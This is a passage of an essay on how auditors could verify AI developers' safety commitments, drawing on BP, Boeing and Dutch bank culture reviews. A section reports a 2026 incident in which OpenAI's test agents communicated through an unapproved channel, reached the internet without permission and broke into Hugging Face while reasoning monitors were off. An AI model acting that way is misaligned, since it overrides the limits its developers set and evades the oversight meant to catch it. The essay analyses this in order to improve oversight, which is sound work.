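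An auditor can guard against this by asking, before each test, whether the result would look any different if the company had broken its promise. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that managers deal with objections properly. Checking that every ticket has a reply is a poor test, because an honest company would always pass and a careless one would pass perhaps 95% of the time. A pass raises the probability of good conduct only to about 51%. Checking server logs to find out whether anyone opened the attachments before replying would be a better test. If an honest company would pass it 95% of the time and a careless one only 20%, a pass raises the probability from 50% to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but auditors could write down similar rough estimates before they start, and drop tests that would barely change their minds.

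### What documents are still good for

Companies should still write things down, because even a document that does little to show a company behaved well can later be excellent evidence that it behaved badly. Investigators could show how Facebook treated big advertisers because employees had written about it. Haddon-Cave could point to hazard H73 because it was still on the list, unclassified.

Written statements also make contradictions provable. The SEC (2019) alleged in its complaint that Facebook's public filings from 2016 until March 2018 presented misuse of user data as hypothetical, although the company had known of a real case since December 2015. The SEC would have had a much harder time making this case if Facebook had only reassured investors in conversation.

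FTC commissioner Christine Wilson (2019) defended the 2019 order partly on these grounds. She said Facebook has to document decisions about privacy risks and send them to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the board, so that knowledge and responsibility are spread through the organisation. Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. He faces civil and even criminal penalties for a false certificate, which gives him a strong reason to find out whether it is true.

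The same reasoning applies to the form about staff objections. If a manager signs that every objection has an answer, and the logs show that he never opened the engineer's results, he cannot later claim that the matter was somebody else's job. The form should list each objection, because a manager who signs under "no outstanding issues" can still say he didn't know about the engineer's.

Chopra objected that the new order still let Facebook decide how much information to harvest, "as long as it creates a paper trail". He has a point, since documenting a bad decision doesn't make it a better one. The proof may also come too late, as it did for the crew of the Nimrod, and it only matters if someone with the power to act looks for it. Careful executives may respond by writing less. Detailed signed records still seem well worth requiring, but an auditor should treat them as claims to check against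 other evidence.

### Scoring AI companies from public documents

Outsiders without access to a company can check only what it publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough such check of AI developers. It covers 16 companies that made eight commitments on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting on safety.

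The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and developed specific criteria for each. A company scored a point if its public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled disagreements.

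OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because with eleven companies at zero and none above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%.

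The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about half. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, even after they had been broken into small pieces. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they did.

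Wang and colleagues state that a zero means they did not find sufficient public evidence, so a company may have kept its commitment without publishing anything. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The scores therefore partly measure how much a company publishes. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, which could reflect better conduct, better documentation or both.

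A company can also earn a point easily. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because none of their models produced either. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. This made the scoring more consistent, but an auditor of conduct would have to weigh the contradictory behaviour.

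The indicator closest to the promise about staff objections is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, did. They may listen to these teams more than their competitors do, or may just have described them better. The researchers left out leaks and press reports, so a company could gain the point by publishing a page about its safety team's authority, and would not lose it if a newspaper revealed that executives had overruled the team on every launch.

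## Testing real decisions against the commitment

A leak can reveal that executives overruled a safety team once, but rarely how often they did so. An auditor with access to the company can find out by reviewing its decisions. To test the promise about staff objections, the auditor checks whether anyone had an unanswered objection on the day of a past release.

Most releases are poor evidence of whether a company means its commitment. If nobody objected, or if the launch was months away and the fix took an afternoon, the company could keep its promise without giving anything up. Auditors can learn more from decisions where keeping it would have delayed a launch, lost a customer or embarrassed an executive, because a company that keeps its word in those cases probably means it.

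### From a list of releases to a finding

The procedure has six steps:

1. *List the decisions in which keeping the promise would have cost something.* The auditor asks for every release in the period, including updates and previews for business partners, and marks those where an objection threatened a date that mattered to someone.
2. *Check the list against records that nobody compiled for the audit.* A release calendar may contain a launch that the company left off its list. An exception log records who got permission to skip a required step, and incident tickets describe problems that somebody may have warned about. Even party invoices can help. An insider said of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, launched in May 2024, that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe", as Futurism reports.
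3. *Draw a sample.* The auditor chooses the cases and does not announce them early, because a company that knows which files the auditor will read can tidy them.
4. *Rebuild who knew what, and when.* Message timestamps, document histories and logs of who opened which file let the auditor draw up a timeline for each person who approved the release.
5. *Compare each objection with its answer.* The auditor checks whether the reply dealt with the main point, and whether anyone did anything as a result.
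6. *Look at who did well afterwards.* A year later, the auditor compares the careers of people who objected with those of people who pushed the release through.

Working out who knew what usually takes the longest. Suppose the engineer filed her objection at 4 p.m., and her manager closed it at 9 the next morning without opening her results. At 10 he sent a summary listing "no open issues" to the executive in charge, who approved the noon release. The company broke its promise, but the executive did not know there was an objection, and the manager did not know what it said. The company could fix this by sending objections straight to whoever approves the release. It would be worse if the executive had read the engineer's results and approved the release without replying, and a new procedure would not fix that.

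### How many decisions to check

An auditor can read forty objections in a few days, but rebuilding a single release decision might take a week, so it is tempting to sample. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a developer made 60 release decisions in two years and broke its promise in three of them. A random sample of ten misses all three breaches only if each of them falls among the 50 decisions left out:

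(50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58) ≈ 0.57

The sample therefore includes at least one breach 43% of the time. A sample of 30 does so 88% of the time.

The auditor still has to recognise the breach. A bad reply may be polite and plausible but wrong in a way only a specialist would notice. If the auditor recognises each sampled breach only half the time, the chance of detecting at least one in a sample of 30 falls from 88% to 58%.

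| Decisions examined | Chance of finding a breach if the auditor recognises every one | Chance if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 43% | 23% |
| 30 at random | 88% | 58% |
| All 20 costly ones, plus 10 others at random | 100%, if all three breaches are among the costly ones | 88%, on the same assumption |
| All 60 | 100% | 88% |

Listing the costly decisions first lets the auditor do as well with 30 files as with 60, but only if the auditor has guessed correctly where the breaches are. The auditor should therefore draw some of the files at random from the other decisions.

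A frontier developer's auditor should probably examine all 60 files anyway. At a week each, they would take about 2,400 of the 20,000 hours available in a conduct audit ten times the size of AstraZeneca's. The auditor should put the remaining effort into recognising breaches. An audit team can measure how well it does this by mixing five invented breaches into the files and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch two, the team should bring in reviewers who know more about AI safety before it adds more files.

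A sample of files, however large, will not include breaches that left no record. If the manager persuaded the engineer over coffee not to object, an auditor could read all 60 files and find no sign of it.

### When senior people set the rules aside

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240, covers fraud in company accounts. It warns that financial auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often alter records or override controls. Auditors must therefore treat management override as a risk at every company, however honest its managers seem, and always test for it. They must also make some tests unpredictable, and may not design tests to favour evidence that supports management.

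The required tests cover three areas, and each has a rough equivalent for the promise about objections.

| What financial auditors test | What they look for | Equivalent for staff objections |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entries and other adjustments to the accounts | Missing entries, entries at the end of the period, and unusual activity that staff know about | Tickets closed, risk ratings lowered or sign-offs reassigned in the last days before a launch |
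| Accounting estimates | Signs that past estimates leaned the way management wanted | Past risk assessments that turned out too optimistic |
| Significant unusual transactions | A real business reason | Releases outside the normal route, such as a "limited preview" with a million users |

Of the tests used in financial audits, the test of journal entries adapts best. At a developer where staff rate each objection from 1 to 5, and only a rating of 3 or more can delay a release, the auditor could list every rating lowered in the 72 hours before a launch. If managers lowered eleven ratings in those hours and none in the following month, new evidence is unlikely to explain the changes.

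It is harder to check that the list of objections is complete. A missing journal entry can leave a gap that an auditor can find, because journal entries have to add up to the closing balances in the accounts, but there is no equivalent total to check a list of objections against.

The IAASB (2025) announced the revised standard on July 8, 2025, in response to worldwide scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. It takes effect for accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts. According to a comparison by Ciferi, the older version let auditors consider their "past experience of the honesty and integrity" of management. The IAASB removed those words because it thought they undermined scepticism, particularly when an auditor returns to the same client for years. People who audit the conduct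 of AI companies where they have friends need this change at least as much.

Under the revised standard, auditors must also learn how any whistleblower programme works, including how managers handle allegations made through it. Auditors of AI developers could adopt this requirement almost unchanged.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests and got a reply about the release schedule. The New York Times reports that, according to the employees, OpenAI then added no security protocols. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

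OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. An auditor could use it and the accompanying technical report to draw up part of the timeline they would want.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned about monitoring during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | An AI agent used an unapproved channel to communicate, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team |
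| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test; they advised that the test need not stop | On-call response staff |
| July 5 | Another alert led to a security investigation | Leaders of the response, who did not realise how significant the agents' communication was |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |

By July 5, several groups at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened, but the people in charge of the response were missing an important part. This suggests that people failed to share information. The e-mails, as the newspaper describes them, look more like a different failing, in which people heard a warning and set it aside.

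OpenAI also discloses that it used monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during the tests involved in the incident. If this was the gap the two employees had in mind, their warning was accurate.

According to Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the press that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and knows it must improve faster. In Yang's account, Pusateri does not explain what anyone did about the two e-mails, which an auditor would need to know.

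Comparing objections with the answers they received is the step most likely to have revealed the problem beforehand. An auditor could have seen without technical knowledge that the executives' reply did not address the objection, but would first have had to search their e-mail. An auditor already on site could also have found the June 27 alert in the incident tickets. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later, so an auditor who visited once a year would probably have come too late.

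Such a finding could have brought the question of monitoring to the board while there was still time to act. It might not have prevented the attack, because it would have shown only that executives had left a warning unanswered, not that the models were about to escape.

The case also shows a gap in the hypothetical promise, which covers only releases. The model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who listed only release decisions would have missed the decisions to keep testing it. A developer that wants its promise to cover the most serious risks should extend it to training runs and internal tests.

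OpenAI has since set a rule that an auditor could test in the same way. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could time the responses to a sample of alerts, but should most closely examine alerts that someone downgraded from "most severe", because downgrading an alert is the easiest way to avoid the rule.

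### A promise with a number in it

OpenAI's 2023 pledge on computing power should have been much easier to audit. In July of that year, the company set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Computing clusters normally log who uses which chips and for how long, so an auditor could have added up the team's use and compared it with the total, without having to judge whether an executive had really listened.

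Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

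One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. A share of 1% to 2% falls well short on either of the first two readings. On the third, OpenAI had until 2027 to catch up and had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, although few people would have expected it to follow through by then. An auditor who had insisted on a definition in July 2023 would have removed that excuse with little effort. The definition should also have covered the quality of the hardware, since an hour on an old chip provides much less computation than an hour on a new one.

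Still, someone has to check whether even a measurable promise is kept. The public learned about the shortfall from anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. An auditor could have read each refused request for chips and asked which project got them instead. These refusals tested the commitment because keeping it would have left fewer chips for other projects. Reviewing them might have shown whether anyone mentioned the 20% before saying no.

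### Judging old decisions fairly

Anyone who reads the two employees' warnings today knows what happened in July. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, therefore makes it hard to judge the executives fairly. Executives at a large AI developer may receive dozens of warnings a month, and most may be about problems that never occur.

In its summary of the July incident, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it writes "could have". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Only "should have" is an admission of fault, since "could have" means just that things might have gone better. An auditor has to decide which wording is right, and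 knowing the outcome will bias them towards "should have".

The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the system OpenAI was using in August, so it does not show what an earlier version would have caught.

Auditors can protect themselves against hindsight in several ways:

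- *Hide the outcome.* One member of the team prepares each file with nothing in it from after the decision, and a colleague who does not know how the release turned out grades it. This won't work for an incident that was on the news, but it will for most of the 60 releases.
- *Include warnings that came to nothing.* To judge the staff who let the test continue on June 27, an auditor could pull fifty similar alerts. If staff had let all fifty tests run without harm, their advice would look reasonable. If they had usually stopped a test when agents did something similar, it would look much worse.
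- *Fail the lucky cases too.* If a manager closed twenty tickets unread and no harm followed, the company still broke its promise twenty times.
- *Look for a lean across many decisions.* Under ISA 240, auditors compare management's past estimates with what later happened. This uses hindsight to look for bias, which is safer than using it to condemn one decision.

A lean toward early release might show up in a developer's mistakes. Suppose ten of its risk assessments turned out to be wrong. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, all ten would favor early release only about once in a thousand times. But the auditor should be careful with this calculation, because releasing a model can reveal that an assessment was too optimistic, whereas withholding one rarely reveals that an assessment was too pessimistic, and some of the lean will come from that difference.

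Companies can also claim that a problem was obvious only in hindsight. But the two employees wrote their e-mails before anyone knew the outcome. If their concerns were clear and specific, an executive who replied only about the launch date cannot use that excuse.

### Motives, promotions and dismissals

Even when an answer was plainly bad, the auditor may not know why. The IAASB's ISA 240 distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act was intentional, but auditors following it do not have to decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. They look for incentives, opportunities and attitudes that make fraud more likely, and investigate when people's answers conflict. A conduct auditor should be similarly cautious about judging motive.

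Comparing similar cases can help an auditor infer motive. Suppose the manager who closed the engineer's ticket handled thirty objections that year. Ten of them threatened a launch date, and he closed eight of those unread. He closed only two of the other twenty unread. If he were just lazy, he should have closed about the same share of each group unread, so the launch dates probably influenced him. That would not prove he knew he was doing wrong, because people under pressure can easily persuade themselves that an objection is weak.

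Records of pay and promotion are useful mostly because they show what the company rewards. If a manager's bonus depends on launching on time and not at all on answering objections, the auditor learns something about the company's priorities without guessing what anyone was thinking. Comparing the careers of employees who objected with those of similar colleagues provides weaker evidence. If four of twelve objectors were promoted and six of twelve colleagues were, the difference could easily be due to chance.

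Dismissals are even harder to test. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent its board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said the dismissal was unconnected with the memo, and that another outlet had given an alleged leak as the reason.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

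ABC News reports that Korbak was told he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the July incident at OpenAI's invitation. He replies that talking to METR was his job. An auditor could check much of what each side claims by reading the policy in force at the time and looking at how colleagues who dealt with METR behaved, though asking each side about its motives would not settle the dispute.

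The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, contains more testable claims. Balesni says he checked in with his managers about his work with outsiders, which should have left messages. Wang says she had asked to have her access to an executive's e-mail removed, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. IT tickets and timestamps could confirm or contradict her account.

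The most useful comparison would be with employees who broke the same rules but had never raised a safety concern. OpenAI's explanation becomes more believable if it fired them too, and less believable if it only gave them a warning. There may be too few such cases to support a firm conclusion. Safety researchers who work with outside organisations also have more opportunities than most staff to break rules about dealing with outsiders. And auditors cannot tell from personnel files which employees kept their own objections to themselves after seeing a colleague fired.

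## Interviewing staff and assessing safety culture

If an employee doesn't raise an objection, it won't appear in the files, and an auditor can learn of it only from her or from someone she told. This is a good reason to accept Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people above all. But one engineer's experience may be unusual, so the auditor also has to find out whether staff normally speak up.

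Investigators in oil refining, aviation, nuclear power and banking assess *safety culture*, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. They interview people of every rank in confidence, survey the workforce anonymously and sometimes sit in on meetings. They also compare managers' accounts with those of their staff, and a large gap between the two is often their most useful finding.

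### BP's refineries

On March 23, 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After a federal safety board urged an independent review, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) did not try to assign blame for the accident, which probably made it easier for people to talk.

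The panel held an evening meeting near each refinery, advertised it in local newspapers and let anyone make a statement. Its staff then interviewed 360 hourly workers for 60 to 90 minutes each. At four refineries they picked BP's own workers from lists that the company and the union had drawn up together. Nobody from BP or the union sat in, and nobody made a transcript. The interviewers promised not to tell BP what workers said and to do all they could to protect confidentiality, but said they could not guarantee it.

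They also interviewed 349 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals, whom they chose partly based on what the workers had told them. This order is sensible because an interviewer who has already heard from the workers knows which of a manager's answers to question. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior refinery managers and with any other manager who wanted a lawyer there.

Meanwhile, technical consultants checked whether the refineries followed their safety procedures or merely had "paper systems". At the Whiting refinery they read two years of quarterly logs for one tower. Every log recorded too much pressure at seven of eight safety devices, yet BP corrected the problem only after the consultants pointed it out.

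In May 2006 the panel surveyed the whole workforce anonymously, and 7,451 of 10,298 people (72%) replied. They agreed or disagreed with 65 statements about *process safety*, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. To protect identities, the panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15. It had to write its own survey, so it could compare refineries and ranks within BP, but not BP with other companies.

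| What people said | Refinery | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In my work group, production comes before process safety | Texas City | 33% | 7% |
| Workers don't bother to report minor incidents | Texas City | 47% | 29% |
| Management does not show by its actions that process safety is a high priority | Toledo | 54% | 12% |
| Pressure to keep operating leads people to cut corners | Toledo | 49% | 14% |

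Many Toledo managers told interviewers that the workers were wrong about some of this, such as how well the refinery maintained its equipment. The panel did not treat survey answers as facts, and the managers may have been right on some points. But it took the size of the gap between the two groups' views as a sign of poor communication and distrust. If half the operators at a refinery think people cut corners and their managers don't know it, the managers have a problem even if the operators are mistaken.

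The panel also judged survey results more strictly than most employers do. Employers are often pleased if 60% of answers are positive, but the panel thought BP's managers should pay attention once about 20% were negative. Toledo had more than twice that level, with 52% of its operators believing they could not challenge management's safety decisions without suffering for it.

Staff can rate a safety culture highly even when it has a real weakness. At Cherry Point, the best of the five refineries, 95% of employees in the jobs closest to process hazards said the culture encouraged them to raise concerns. The panel still worried about overconfidence there, because staff were so sure of their own methods that they sometimes resented safety checks from head office.

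BP's leaders had misread the evidence they did have, taking a fall in everyday worker injuries as a sign that process safety was fine too. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered a review of safety culture at makers of large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, selected a panel of experts, who worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published their results in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

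The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each at least an hour long. They also analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had carried out, but ran none of their own. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations.

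At Boeing, as at BP, senior managers and other staff saw the safety culture differently. Boeing had opened a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The experts could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns. A manager who decided people's pay and promotions might also have to investigate a report from within his chain of command. An auditor who only counted Speak Up reports could easily have mistaken employees' distrust of the system for a lack of problems.

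Boeing measured its safety training by how many people completed it, not by what they learned. When the experts asked for data on whether certain reforms were working, Boeing did not provide any. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. Together, these facts suggest that Boeing had put more effort into announcing a safety culture than into checking whether it had one, though they don't prove that its leaders were indifferent to safety.

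One of the experts' arguments is weaker. They took it as a bad sign that employees asked them so few questions, even though Boeing tells its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen". But Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand, and people who think they are being audited rarely question the auditor.

The Boeing report is also harder to check than the BP one, because it mostly uses words such as "many" and "some", while the BP panel printed percentages by job. Readers cannot tell whether a tenth of the interviewees distrusted Speak Up or nearly all did. A conduct auditor should publish how many interviewees gave each answer.

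### How the Dutch central bank examines a boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began to examine behaviour and culture at financial companies after the 2008 crisis. It concentrates on the people at the top. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 guide for other supervisors, explains the method.

The examiners first pick one important decision, such as a merger or a product launch, because people find it easier to describe what they did in a real case than to describe their culture. They read the minutes and ask each board member to fill in a self-assessment. Some directors have instead sent a CV, or a letter saying they did not understand the questions.

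In interviews, the examiners ask for stories about specific events and listen for words that keep coming up. At one company, board members often mentioned "respect". The examiners asked each member what the word meant and concluded that the members still didn't know each other well and were too polite to criticise one another plainly.

The examiners may also survey employees, and towards the end of the examination two of them usually watch a board meeting. They note who speaks and how often, whose comments have an effect, and whether the chair leaves room for disagreement, but pay little attention to the subject under discussion. DNB admits that one meeting is not enough to support major conclusions, so it uses the visit mainly to check an impression formed in other ways.

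Each examiner sorts the findings alone before the team compares them, and the team accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Colleagues who took no part then challenge the result. The team then rates the risk red, orange or green, depending on how soon the company needs to change, and faces a second challenge. This procedure would suit a conduct audit well because one persuasive witness or one confident examiner would be less able to decide the outcome.

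By 2015 DNB had done more than 50 of these examinations. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture, though DNB picks companies that worry it, so the average board is probably better. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), which looks back at 19 banks examined since 2015, reports that most had tried to improve how they reach decisions. But roughly half had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and these banks were even worse than the others at letting people challenge decisions. A developer's high opinion of its own culture is therefore poor evidence that the culture is good.

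One bank in the review had put risk management high on its agenda, but its top managers gave attention only to commercial successes, never to deals that staff had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered more than managing risk. At an AI developer, an auditor could ask who received a message of thanks from the chief executive in the past year, and whether any of them had delayed a launch.

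### Do culture scores predict anything?

These methods would be of little use if companies with good scores had just as many accidents as those with bad ones. The nuclear industry is a natural place to check, because its plants resemble one another and keep detailed safety records. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared safety culture with safety performance across American nuclear plants. Two of the three worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for an industry body. They found that plants where staff described a better safety culture tended to do better on some measures of performance, but the correlations were modest.

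Linking culture scores to performance is difficult partly because the sample is small. The United States had only about 65 nuclear sites at the time, and with so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.24 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a correlation of 0.4 would mean that culture scores accounted for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in performance.

Cause and effect are also unclear. A good culture may prevent failures, but staff may also rate their plant's culture lower just after an embarrassing shutdown. A rich owner could pay for both new equipment and better managers, so culture and performance improve together without either causing the other. People also report more small problems in a healthy culture, which can make a good plant's record look worse than a bad one's. Researchers could learn more by measuring culture first and then following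 performance for several years, particularly at plants where the culture had changed.

A newer peer-reviewed study examined culture and safety indicators in the clean-up of nuclear waste in the United States. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023), from a group of US energy contractors, explains the study to safety staff with no research training.

The Texas City disaster supports the same conclusion as the correlations, with the same uncertainty. In January 2005, two months before the disaster, consultants reported that staff were worried about the state of the equipment and that training was inadequate. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed among its main risks that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". These assessments were right but did not prevent the disaster. However, in 2004 other consultants had been just as harsh about Toledo, which had no comparable disaster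 in those years. A bad safety culture seems to make an accident more likely, but it doesn't show where or when one will happen.

There are far too few frontier developers to repeat the nuclear study on them. An auditor should therefore use a bad score mainly to decide where to look next, and should not fail a company on the score alone.

The auditor can also measure whether staff have a "safety-conscious work environment", in which they can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC expects nuclear plants to maintain one, as its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* explains. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study for the NRC, calls this an important component of safety culture but not the same thing. The promise about staff objections depends mostly on this component.

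### Europe's test of a "healthy risk culture"

AI developers already have a standard of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has a safety and security chapter that commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists some signs of such a culture: leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. In such a culture, anonymous surveys also find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. The company also acts on internal reports, reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against those who inform the authorities.

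This is a good list, and an auditor could use most of it as criteria. But the code gives the signs only as examples, so a company can rely on the easy ones, such as the yearly reminder. It also sets no pass mark for the survey. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 are safety researchers. If all 60 were afraid to raise concerns and everyone else was comfortable doing so, the company could truthfully report that 98% of its staff feel free to speak up. The auditor should ask for the researchers' results separately.

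### What staff are free to tell an auditor

Most employees of AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws may not protect them when they speak to an auditor. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or breaches of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private auditors among these recipients. An engineer who tells an auditor that her manager closes tickets unread may therefore have to rely on the company's goodwill.

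The dispute over Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR, and his dismissal from OpenAI, may also make her hesitate.

Former staff may be freer to talk, unless they signed an agreement restricting what they can say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the clause and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. While such agreements are in force, auditors will hear too little from the former staff who have the most to complain about.

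Confidentiality agreements can also restrict auditors. The Boeing experts signed agreements with Boeing and the FAA that kept proprietary information out of their report and prevented them from using assistants to gather evidence.

A developer could fix most of this by writing to all current staff and everyone who left in the past three years. In the letter, the developer would say that they may tell the auditor anything about how the company makes safety decisions, regardless of any agreement they have signed, and that the company will not ask who spoke. It could exclude a few real secrets, such as how the company protects its model weights. If a developer refuses to send such a letter, the auditor should report the refusal.

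### How interviews and surveys go wrong

Each of the common faults leaves some trace in the data.

| Fault | How it shows | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coached answers | Several people use the same phrase, and know the policy well but cannot describe a recent case | Ask what any briefing covered, then ask for names, dates and files |
| Fear of being identified | Few replies from certain teams, many "don't know" answers about retaliation, or a survey much gloomier than the interviews | Hold interviews off site, and let an outside firm keep the survey data |
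| Small teams | Blanks in the results, or a tiny team merged into a cheerful department | Combine similar small teams, or interview all their members |
| Missing leavers | Scores rise just after a wave of departures | Interview people who left, and report their answers separately |
| Grudges | Complaints cluster around a dispute over jobs or pay | Look for support from people with no stake in the dispute |

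Staff departures can raise a safety culture score by a surprising amount. If 28 people on a safety team of 40 feel free to object, the team scores 70%. If ten of the other twelve resign, the score rises to 93% (28 of 30), although nobody has changed their mind and the company has lost most of its critics.

Small teams are harder to survey, because the minimum group size that protects people's anonymity also hides their team's results. Under BP's minimum of 15, a team of twelve that tests models for biological weapons risk would get no result of its own, even though its answers might matter more than anyone else's. Interviews work better for such teams, but the auditor has to be careful about quoting them, since colleagues can often recognise a person from a single remark.

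Grudges are common too. At Whiting, BP's own maintenance workers said the contractors did poor work, but they also thought the contractors were taking their jobs. They may have been right about the work, so the auditor should check such a complaint rather than discard it.

### Five questions about the promise

For the promise about staff objections, an auditor could ask engineers and managers the same five questions:

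1. "Tell me about the last time you were worried about the safety of a model. What did you do about it?"
2. "Think of an objection that somebody answered. Who answered it, and did anything change?"
3. "When did a safety concern last delay a release, and how have the people who raised it got on since?"
4. "If you found a serious problem two hours before a launch, whom would you tell, and what do you think would happen?"
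5. "Who has left in the past two years and would answer these questions differently from you?"

None of these questions can be answered with yes or no, and none mentions the policy, so people cannot simply recite it. The first can bring out objections that people had but never raised. The third asks about consequences without using the word "retaliation", which tends to make people defensive. The fifth gives the auditor a list of former staff that the company did not choose.

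Suppose the auditor puts these questions to thirty engineers and ten managers. All ten managers say that anyone can hold up a launch. Only four of the engineers can recall somebody doing so, and eleven describe a worry they never raised, usually because they had heard what happened to the engineer whose ticket was closed unread. The auditor can publish those numbers without identifying anyone, and without asking the company to attest to a witness's story, as Apollo may have to do at OpenAI. The auditor should then check the eleven worries against the test results and release papers to find out how many were well founded.

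## Writing and publishing the opinion

By now the auditor of the promise about staff objections has sixty release files, a set of server logs and notes from forty interviews. The people who rely on the audit will see almost none of this evidence. They will read a few sentences of opinion, and some will read only the first sentence.

Financial auditors choose among four forms of opinion. The choice depends on whether the auditor found something wrong or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem affects only one part of the subject or all of it.

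| Form | When an auditor uses it | Wording for the promise about objections |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The evidence is sufficient and there is no serious problem | "In our opinion, the company released no model in 2025 or 2026 while a safety objection from staff was unanswered." |
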